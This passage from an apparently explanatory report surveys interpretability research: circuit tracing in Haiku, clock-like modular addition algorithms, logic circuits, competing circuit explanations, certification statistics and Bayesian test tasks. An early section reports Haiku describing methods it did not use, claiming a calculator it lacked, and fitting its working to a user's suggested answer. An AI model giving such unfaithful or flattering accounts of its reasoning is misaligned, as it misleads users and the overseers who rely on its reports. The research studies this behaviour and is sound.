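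To add 36 and 59, Haiku used parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another found the last digit with a feature that promotes answers ending in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

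When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method people learn at school. The graph contained the same estimate and digit features as before, so Haiku had not described the method it used.

By Levesque's standard, Haiku was still adding, because its method combines entries from a table of digit pairs with other information. Unlike carrying, however, this method works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Otherwise, the closest number with the right last digit will be wrong. That is easy with two-digit numbers, but eight-digit numbers would require an estimate accurate to about one part in 20 million.

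Haiku also wrote out steps that did not produce its answer. On a problem that required cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation in the graph, but they acknowledge that the graph is too incomplete to rule one out. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph did show Haiku computing the root.

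In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had got 4 by hand. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755, so a reader who checked only that number might have taken 0.8 for a rough calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently ended at the new one. On the square-root problem, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

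### What circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of the computation.

Some of the model's computation is missing from the graph because the imitation is imperfect. The imitation's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku. The graph represents the missing part as "error nodes", which influence features but have no explanation. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a smaller, 18-layer model by running the imitation in place of the real MLPs. On a set of tokens that excluded the easiest ones, the altered model made the same top prediction as the original only half the time.

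The method also takes the attention heads' behaviour as given, so it can show what information moved between positions but not why. Haiku answered B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traced this answer to a feature on the text after "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap for a test of reasoning, because choosing the relevant information is often the hard part.

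Longer chains are also harder to trace. When the researchers changed a feature in both the imitation and the real model, the effects one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

### Different algorithms for the same sums

In a small enough network, researchers can account for almost the whole computation. Neel Nanda and colleagues did so in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest, but after much more training it answered nearly all the others correctly too.

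The algorithm they read from its weights resembles adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, and 8 + 7 is indeed 3 more than 12. The network combines the angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, for example

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then gives each possible answer c to a + b the score

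cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The right answer scores 1. On a circle with 113 positions, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, so the network uses several circles with different values of w. Only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, showed that networks can learn a different algorithm from the same training data. These networks again place the numbers on a circle, but take the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. On the clock face, 8 + 7 and 1 + 2 both come to 3. The midpoint of 8 and 7 is at 225 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees, which are opposite directions on the same line.

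The midpoint method cannot distinguish some sums using one circle. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre. The network therefore needs other circles to distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design, and some networks combined several. Both algorithms work on sums the network has not seen, so a tester could not identify the algorithm from correct answers to new questions.

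Larger language models seem to do arithmetic less systematically, by combining narrow rules. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described these rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). One neuron might respond when a number falls in a certain range and another when it leaves a certain remainder after division, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit. Together they usually make the right answer the most probable, though no single neuron computes the sum. Ameisen and colleagues found features of the same kind in Haiku, where several rules of thumb also worked together instead of one coherent procedure.

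Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark give a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), where they found that large models represent a number by its size and its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these parts of the activations preserved much of the models' accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely describe the same thing, since a feature for numbers ending in 6 picks out one position on the circle that repeats every 10. But some of their features, such as one for sums that start with 95, do not fit on any circle. The tool used to describe a model's arithmetic therefore partly determines how algorithmic it looks.

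Part of Haiku's method follows from its architecture. Each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature that reads the two numbers directly is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so their combined total is the same, and at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, making the feature active for a sum that isn't 5. A network of this kind therefore needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum, which Haiku's digit table provides.

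### Propositional logic

Arithmetic is a narrow test of reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses logic problems instead. In a typical one, A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B". The model has to say immediately whether C is true. In this case it is, but if B were true, C would be false. The problems covered 11 rules of logic and took one or two steps. The researchers tested Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

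They copied activations from the original problem into the changed one and measured how far the model's answer moved back towards "true". The activations that mattered most were at the truth values of A and B in the early layers, at the end of the definition of C in the middle layers, and at the end of the question in the late layers.

This sequence might just have followed the order of the prompt. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment that compared prompts giving the facts first with prompts giving the definition first. They replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with averages, one layer at a time. In both prompt orders, the facts mattered in the earliest layers, then the definition, then the question. On harder problems, the facts also kept more influence in the late layers.

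Certain attention heads seem to carry out these steps. Some mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, some gather information within a part, and some attend to the truth values. When Chen and colleagues disabled the leading heads of all three kinds in the larger Qwen model, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to guessing. Disabling other heads had almost no effect. The results for other models were less clear. Mistral's accuracy also fell sharply when they disabled other heads, and Llama was right only 60% of the time before they disabled any.

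The study used only problems that a model answered correctly in both the original and the changed version. Qwen answered both versions correctly for about three-quarters of the problems, but Llama and Mistral did so for only 35% to 40%. Since the right answer differs between the two versions, a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time, so many of the Llama and Mistral cases could be lucky guesses.

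More importantly, the results show when each part of the problem matters but not how the model evaluates it. Chen and colleagues did not work out what the MLPs compute, and the MLPs may be where the model evaluates "not A or not B" as "true". A formula with two variables has only four possible cases, so the model could look up the answer in a small stored table. Testing longer formulas would help distinguish a table from a procedure, as longer sums did for the adding machines.

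### Separating recall from reasoning

Some researchers look for a general difference between recall and reasoning rather than tracing one task at a time. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Yihuai Hong and colleagues compared models' activations on questions that mostly require reasoning with those on questions that mostly require memory. They found directions that separate the two, and steering activations along these directions changed how well the models did on reasoning problems.

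These directions evidently affect the answers, but they do not identify any procedure for producing them. Like the probes that detect a task's format, they may also partly reflect subject and wording.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looks for the difference between memorisation and reasoning in the weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose one direction is used only to recite one of 1,000 training passages. Its curvature might be 100 for that passage and zero for the other 999, an average of 0.1. Another direction might support grammar that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 for each and so an average of 1. The direction used for memorising is flatter on average, so removing the flattest directions should remove memorised text first.

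Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 17 million weights, and a full table of how they interact would have about 280 trillion entries. The researchers use K-FAC, which approximates this table with two smaller ones of about 17 million entries each.

Removing the flat directions made models recite much less memorised text. Logical reasoning and answering questions from facts in the prompt were largely unaffected, but models got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts the prompt didn't supply.

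Arithmetic got worse along with memory, which fits the digit table in Haiku. But low average curvature does not prove that a model memorised its answers, because a sound procedure would also have low curvature if few passages required it. The paper suggests that arithmetic relies on specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the specific sums.

### Sparse networks and decomposed weights

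Ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because almost every component connects to every other. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, about 999 out of 1,000 in the sparsest models.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and uses an attention head to copy that information to the end of the text. The parts that carry out these steps could still do the task after the rest of the network was removed.

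Another task required the network to track how deeply brackets were nested, which it did by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that long texts would dilute the average and cause errors. A behavioural test could have found these errors too, but only if the tester had thought to try long texts. The main drawback is that sparse networks take far more computation to train than ordinary networks of similar ability, and the ones in the study were very small by current standards.

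Parameter decomposition can be applied to ordinary networks after training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Given activations x, part c computes the number v_c·x and outputs u_c multiplied by that number. If v_c is (1, 0), u_c is (0, 3) and x is (2, 5), the part computes 2 and outputs (0, 6).

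There are many ways to split a matrix like this. The method looks for one in which any given text needs only a few parts and removing the others doesn't change the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) traces the idea to the observation that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so researchers should look for them there. An earlier version of the method removed random combinations of the unneeded parts. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, which is a much stricter test.

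They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and traced how it chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They also edited its weights by hand, which changed its predictions about emotions as they expected. Many of the parts they found in the attention layers spanned several heads, which is a reason for caution about studies, such as that of Chen and colleagues, that assign a role to each head.

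Researchers have begun to extend these methods to larger models, but only partly so far. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) save computation by decomposing only the parts of a model needed for chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation required for the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with very little effect on other text.

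*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) covers models as large as Qwen3-8B, but its main comparison decomposes only one weight matrix per model. Its method links each part of the matrix to a feature that the part reads or writes. To check whether the parts were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. For parts of Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method, but only 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. A method that works on a four-layer model may therefore fail on a larger one.

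Cao and colleagues also recovered the weights behind a known circuit for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. This mechanism has several steps, but completing these sentences is very different from solving an unfamiliar problem.

### How widely a mechanism applies

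A mechanism found on one prompt might work only on very similar prompts, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 in ordinary text. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45, and in a list of academic references, where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

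This is better evidence of generality than a hundred more sums in the same format, because Haiku used the same digit table in texts that did not ask for a sum. But a circuit for one task is not evidence of general reasoning. The finding concerns only one step of addition, and Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how Haiku recognises that a reference calls for addition or how it finds the numbers to add.

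The examples are also short. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Most of the problems in these studies take one or two steps, and the researchers often required an immediate answer. Haiku 3.5 was a capable model in 2024, but current systems may do the same tasks differently.

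## What experiments on internal structure can prove

Researchers who say that a network carries out an algorithm usually mean that the algorithm correctly predicts what happens when they change the network's activations. In the Dallas example, an algorithm that first finds the state predicts that replacing Texas with California will produce Sacramento. But a different algorithm might make the same predictions, and a flexible enough method of analysis can attribute an algorithm to a network that does not use it.

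### One network, two explanations

Consider a small network that should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, copy the inputs. A third, h3, is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network outputs 1 if h1 + h2 − 2h3 is above 0.5. The blog post *Paper spotlight: is interpreting neural networks mathematically well defined?* (2025) uses an example of this kind to show that two people can correctly describe one network in incompatible ways. One of them might group the terms like this:

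h1 + h2 − 2h3 = (h1 − h3) + (h2 − h3)

The first bracket is 1 if only the first input is on, and the second is 1 if only the second input is on. The output unit then checks whether either bracket is 1, which makes it an OR gate. The other person might write:

h1 + h2 − 2h3 = (h1 + h2 − h3) + (1 − h3) − 1

Now the first bracket is 1 if at least one input is on, and the second is 1 unless both inputs are on. The total is above 0.5 only if both brackets are 1, so the output unit is an AND gate. The two descriptions have different intermediate results, and we can't determine which is right even if we know every weight and activation.

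Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed every interchange intervention, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of the same network equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the general reason for this last result. Even when a network and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, their agreement does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

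The problem extends beyond tiny networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, circuits with no parts in common can perform the same task in a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup attention heads in the "Mary and John" circuit that compensate for other heads but work differently. If a researcher disables a head and the answer stays the same, that head may still have been contributing to the answer until a backup took over.

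Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have one true description. A biologist can explain an animal's behaviour by the firing of neurons, or explain that firing by channels opening in the cell, and neither level is more real. On this view, researchers should judge a description by how well it helps them predict and intervene for their purpose.

That is a good answer for the small network above, which computes intermediate results under either description. It is less satisfying if a model works through the steps of a problem under one description and looks up the answer under another, because whether the model reasons, in the sense used here, depends on which is true. To tell them apart, researchers need an experiment for which the two descriptions predict different results, such as a test on a new kind of input.

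### Maps that supply the algorithm

A network may spread one variable, such as a carry, over many activations. To find it, researchers often use an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns the activations at one layer into a new list of numbers, a few of which should hold the variable. Researchers replace those numbers with the ones from another input, reverse the map and run the rest of the network.

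For example, suppose a variable is the sum of two activations. If we ignore a scaling factor, the map can turn activations of (3, 1) into their sum and difference, (4, 2). If the sum for another input is 10, the researcher replaces the 4 with 10 to get (10, 2) and reverses the map, which gives activations of (6, 4). This map is linear because it only adds weighted activations.

Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one to make the network's answer after each swap match the algorithm's. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new inputs that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

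Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes meaningless if the map may be arbitrarily complex. Under five assumptions, some map will match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The assumptions are:

- There is a countable list of possible inputs, as there is for text.
- The activations at every layer still determine the input exactly.
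- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Such a map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose activations that produce that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network does. An overly powerful probe has the same problem when it computes the carry itself.

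Their experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used sentences of the "Mary and John" kind and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order the second time. In language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million weights, a complex map reached 100% accuracy even when the weights were still random and the model had therefore learned nothing about names or sentences.

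A natural response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps matched the algorithm well only after training, roughly when the model could do the task. This makes them look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that impression. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have supplied part of the answer.

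Whether linear maps are enough depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that small recurrent networks can store variables in a non-linear form, but that nobody had found a pretrained language model whose computation relied on storing them that way. This may be partly because most researchers had searched with linear methods.

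Linear maps can also find connections that the network does not normally use. In *Parasite Features* (2026), a linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This map was of a more flexible type than a simple rotation, but simple rotations failed on tasks that needed the extra flexibility.

Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the search on an untrained network, which should fail the test, and by trying the trained map on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. The problem does not arise if researchers copy activations unchanged, as in the four-step Dallas procedure, because there is no trained map that could produce the result itself.

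### Cut-offs and prompts

Researchers also have to decide how large an effect a component must have to count as part of a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a procedure with two such thresholds, K and P. For each of 1,000 prompts, the procedure selects the top K% of components by their estimated effect on the answer. The circuit contains every component that appears in at least a fraction P of these selections. If a head is among the top components for 600 prompts, it belongs to the circuit when P is 0.5 but not when P is 0.7, even though the network is the same.

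Averaging over prompts can hide differences in how a model handles examples of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods return one circuit per task without checking for such differences. A model that recalls some sums and calculates others would still appear to have a single addition circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which different templates for the same kind of sentence led to systematically different circuits. It also cites evidence that some circuits are stable. In Gemma 2B, for instance, the circuit that matches verbs to subjects was much the same in English and Spanish.

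Even a perfect result on one set of prompts guarantees nothing about the next prompt. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that if an algorithm correctly describes a system on a finite set of inputs, one can construct another system that the algorithm describes equally well on those inputs but not on one additional input. Suppose a machine adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 by carrying digits, except for 58 + 67, where it returns an answer its builder stored. Experiments on the other 9,999 sums would all support the description "it carries".

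### The information distance

If a claim names a definite set of experiments and a cut-off, researchers can ask how many trials they need to establish it. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a November 2026 preprint by Diaoxuan He, Wu and colleagues, gives a general answer. Its theory covers claims that some property of a network's mechanism is above a certain value, for example that swapping three particular heads gives the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. A certificate is a rule that accepts such a claim with probability at most α if the claim is false, however long the experiment runs.

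The number of trials depends on how easily the available experiments can distinguish the true mechanism θ from the mechanisms θ′ that would make the claim false. He and colleagues call this the information distance, D*:

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a × KL(P_θ,a ‖ P_θ′,a)

Here a is a type of experiment, w_a is the share of trials that use it, and P_θ,a gives the probabilities of its outcomes under mechanism θ. KL measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is the extra loss used earlier for coin predictions, but with natural logarithms. Among the mechanisms under which the claim is false, the formula finds the one that is hardest to tell from the true mechanism, assuming the researcher divides the trials among the experiments in the best way.

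If D* is zero, some mechanism that makes the claim false produces the same data, or comes as close to it as one likes. A certificate with α = 0.05 then accepts the claim at most 5% of the time, even if it is true and however much data the researcher collects. If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, this is 2.996 / 0.1, or about 30 trials.

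The example of the three heads shows where such a number comes from. There is only one type of experiment, and the nearest false case is a success rate of exactly 90%. If the true rate is p, then

D* = p ln(p / 0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.1)

If a swap always works, D* is 0.105 and the minimum is about 28 trials. A direct calculation gives 29, since a swap that works 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of working that many times in a row.

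The number of trials rises steeply as the true rate approaches the cut-off. The table compares the theoretical minimum with the median number of trials in He and colleagues' simulated tests of a small recurrent network.

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average trials | Trials needed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
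| 90.5% | 0.0001 | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the gap to the cut-off roughly quadruples the amount of data needed. The tests needed more data than the minimum partly because they had to find a set of units that worked among 42 candidates. A researcher who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can provably approach the minimum as α becomes very small.

### Same answers, different insides

To show a case in which D* is zero, He and colleagues constructed two noisy networks. In one of them, each of four units reads the other three. The other is a one-way chain in which each unit copies the previous one correctly 69.7% of the time. The tester sets the first unit of either network. Two steps later, she reads that same unit in the first network, or the third unit in the chain. In the chain, the signal arrives correctly if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

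0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578

The noise in the first network gives it the same probability, so we can't tell the networks apart however many of these trials we run. If we also record one internal unit, we reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces that to about four trials.

The two networks match only at this delay. A tester who read the output after one step would see a clear difference, so the example shows the limits of one behavioural test rather than of behavioural testing in general. He and his colleagues also prove that, for any single delay the tester chooses, every network of the first kind, with units that feed back into one another, has a one-way counterpart that matches it at that delay.

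They then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Every network was 100% accurate. To find which units stored whether the count was odd or even, they replaced some units' activations with those from a different string and let the network read on. For example, suppose the network has read 110, the replacement activations come from when it read 100, and the remaining digits are 010. If the replaced units store whether the count is odd or even, the network's final answer should change from odd to even.

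The size of a circuit was the smallest number of units whose replacement gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four, so networks with perfect accuracy differed in how many units carried the information. The 90% cut-off is less demanding than it sounds, because in half of the 512 cases both beginnings contained an odd number of 1s or both an even number, and the answer should not have changed. A set of units could pass by giving the predicted answer in all of those cases and in only about 80% of the cases where the answer should have changed.

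He and colleagues found similar differences among six small language models with GPT-2's design. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the "Mary and John" sentences. The table shows how often swapping the best two, three or four attention heads gave the predicted name in four of the models.

| Model | Best two heads | Best three | Best four | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
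| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 2 | 2 |

The last three models differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Their circuits are the same size at the 90% cut-off but not at 95%. Raising the cut-off from 90% to 91% would add a head to three of the six circuits. A statement such as "GPT-2 uses three heads for this task" is therefore incomplete without the cut-off.

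### Testing claims about larger models

He and colleagues next tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were completing the "Mary and John" sentences, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads that carried the answer and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then wrote down each claim, such as "at most three heads are enough at the 90% cut-off", and how many trials they predicted it would take to establish. Each later trial used a fresh pair of prompts.

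They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. They had predicted a range for the number of trials, expecting it to be right 80% of the time, and it was right in 89% of cases. Every set of heads they accepted also passed on a separate sample of prompts.

The result shows that the statistical method used by He and colleagues works on real models and that they can predict the resources it needs. It does not mean that 99% of published claims about circuits are true, because they chose claims that the pilot had already supported, with estimated success rates more than 0.2 percentage points above the cut-off.

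The usual practice of testing many sets on one batch of prompts and reporting the best is much less reliable than the new method. With 100 prompts, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, because one of the sets often did well by luck. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 16%. The new method accepted none in 3,600 tests.

Showing that no smaller set of heads would work is harder, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs of heads, and ruling them all out took over 100,000 trials. For six of the 16 combinations of model and task, He and colleagues found the exact circuit size at the 90% cut-off. On the capital-cities task, for example, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model needed two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-weight versions each needed three.

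### From certified circuits to reasoning

The theory seems sound, and the tests on language models are unusually careful because the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand. But the paper is very new, and nobody seems to have published a response or repeated the experiments.

Its results are also weaker evidence about reasoning than the word "mechanism" suggests. The certified claims identify which heads carry the information that determines the answer, on prompts drawn from a fixed set of templates. In the capitals task, the two prompts name different countries, and the researchers swap heads at the last position in the text. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the heads may have carried either "Italy" or the finished answer, "Rome". A model that looked up the capital in a stored table could pass the test in either case.

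Certification also does not solve the problem of overly flexible maps. He and colleagues note that their method could test variables found with trained maps, as well as sets of heads. Suppose a researcher applied it to one of the untrained Pythia models with Sutter and colleagues' complex map. Since the swaps always gave the predicted answer, about 30 trials might be enough to certify a success rate above 90%. The claim would be true even though the model had learned nothing about the task. Certification limits how often researchers accept false claims, much as a calibration test catches wrong frequencies, but it does not ensure that a true claim is informative.

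Some limited claims about reasoning could already fit He and colleagues' framework. A researcher could claim that, for at least 90% of two-step questions from a stated source, replacing the activations for the intermediate answer changes the final answer as predicted. She would copy the activations unchanged, use questions with different second steps to rule out a copied final answer, and include wordings that weren't used to choose the layer. If the claim held, it would be evidence that, on that kind of question, the model computes and uses the intermediate quantities a problem calls for, which is the third claim from the start of the report.

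No one has yet stated the claim "this model reasons" in such a form. To do so, researchers would have to define a population of unfamiliar problems from many subjects and list the intermediate results each one requires. Listing them is difficult because many problems have several sound solutions, and a model may use one that nobody has listed. Researchers would also have to show that the model uses suitable steps in nearly every subject, which is more like ruling out every smaller circuit than finding one that works.

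## Studies that apply both kinds of test to the same model

Some researchers compare a model's answers with an exact standard and then examine the computation that produced them. Most use small artificial tasks because these let them calculate the right probability for every prediction.

### Tasks with an exact posterior

Agarwal and colleagues call such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". Each task has a formula for the right prediction and far too many possible hidden rules for a network to memorise.

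In the matching task, a program secretly pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. It shows the pairs one at a time, and the network has to predict each output before seeing it. After k pairs, the outputs already used are impossible and the other 20 − k are equally likely, so the entropy (the remaining uncertainty in bits) is

H = log2(20 − k)

After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain, each with a probability of 1/8, so the entropy is 3 bits. The first pair lowers the entropy by 0.07 bits, while going from two remaining outputs to one lowers it by 1 bit.

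There are 20! possible matchings, or about 2.4 × 10^18, and training used at most about 10 million of them. The main network was a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights. On 2,000 new matchings, the entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average, although a comparison table in the same paper gives 0.007.

A network can match the correct entropy while giving all its probability to wrong outputs. For example, its entropy would also be 3 bits if it gave a probability of 1/8 to each of eight outputs it had already seen. So Agarwal and colleagues also compared the network's full set of probabilities with the correct ones. For inputs the network had not yet seen, only about 2.7% of the probability was misplaced.

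Another task uses a hidden Markov model, a system whose hidden state changes at random and affects what an observer sees. Suppose a machine in state A prints red 80% of the time, and in state B 20% of the time. After each print, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. If the two states start out equally likely, one red raises the probability of A to 0.8. The machine may then switch, so before the next print the probability of A is

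0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second red raises the probability to 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.052) = 0.92. Counting the reds is not enough, because recent prints are better evidence of the current state than old ones. The actual task had five states and five symbols. Each sequence had new probabilities, which the network had to read from the start of the prompt.

A third task tests recall. The network reads 16 pairs of symbols and then has to supply the partner of a given symbol. The table compares a transformer with Mamba, an LSTM and an MLP. Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it, but in Mamba the current token has more control over what the summary keeps. The MLP receives the whole sequence at once but has no attention heads.

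| Design | Matching, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not given |

The figures for hidden states depend heavily on how the researchers set up and trained each network. Another transformer in the paper, with about the same number of weights, had an error of 0.000075 bits, some 650 times lower than that of the transformer in the table. The LSTM's failure may therefore be partly due to its training, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

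They then gave the better transformer longer sequences than it had trained on. Its error rose from 0.000075 bits at 20 steps to 0.013 at 30 and 0.029 at 50, with no sudden jump after step 20. They also trained a version with no attention in the top two layers. That version's error was 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. The largest possible entropy over five states is 2.32 bits. A tester who kept to the training length would have rated both networks as nearly perfect.

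### What the network has to keep track of

The network can make the best prediction without weighing all 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) possible matchings. If it records which outputs have already appeared and spreads the probability evenly over the rest, its probabilities are exactly right at every step. This takes only 20 yes-or-no records. If no input appears twice, the network can ignore the inputs. Agarwal and colleagues similarly explain the LSTM's success by noting that the set of outputs already seen contains all the information needed for the prediction and fits in a summary of fixed size.

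The close match therefore rules out memorised matchings, but it does not show that the network tracks hypotheses one by one. Spreading probability evenly is still a sound inference, because Bayes' rule reduces to it on this task, but it is very simple, and the figure of 20! greatly exaggerates its difficulty. The hidden-state task is better evidence, since a network that only keeps a list of the symbols it has seen would fail. To succeed at every step, a network must keep something equivalent to the five probabilities and update them.

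Agarwal and colleagues also examined the networks' activations. At each position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of the second position's value the head brings into the first. In the first layer of the matching network, the keys for different symbols pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so a query could pick out one symbol without the others. In later layers, the queries mainly matched the keys of hypotheses that were still possible. The attention heads' outputs lay along a curve, ordered by the entropy of the right prediction.

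Late in training, the low-entropy end of this curve spread out and the network's predictions near the end of each sequence improved, although the attention patterns hardly changed. Disabling any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and disabling one head in the first layer did far more damage than disabling any other head. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network sets up the hypotheses, eliminates the impossible ones and then refines its probabilities.

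Disabling layers showed that the network needs all of them. The curve is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. As long as no input repeats, the entropy in the matching task depends only on how many pairs the network has read, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position in the text. A network that represented only its position would also produce such a curve.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

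In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) designed tasks on which spreading probability evenly does badly. The 16 symbols are numbered 0 to 15. Half the time, the program picks any matching at random, and otherwise it picks a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around to 0 after 15.

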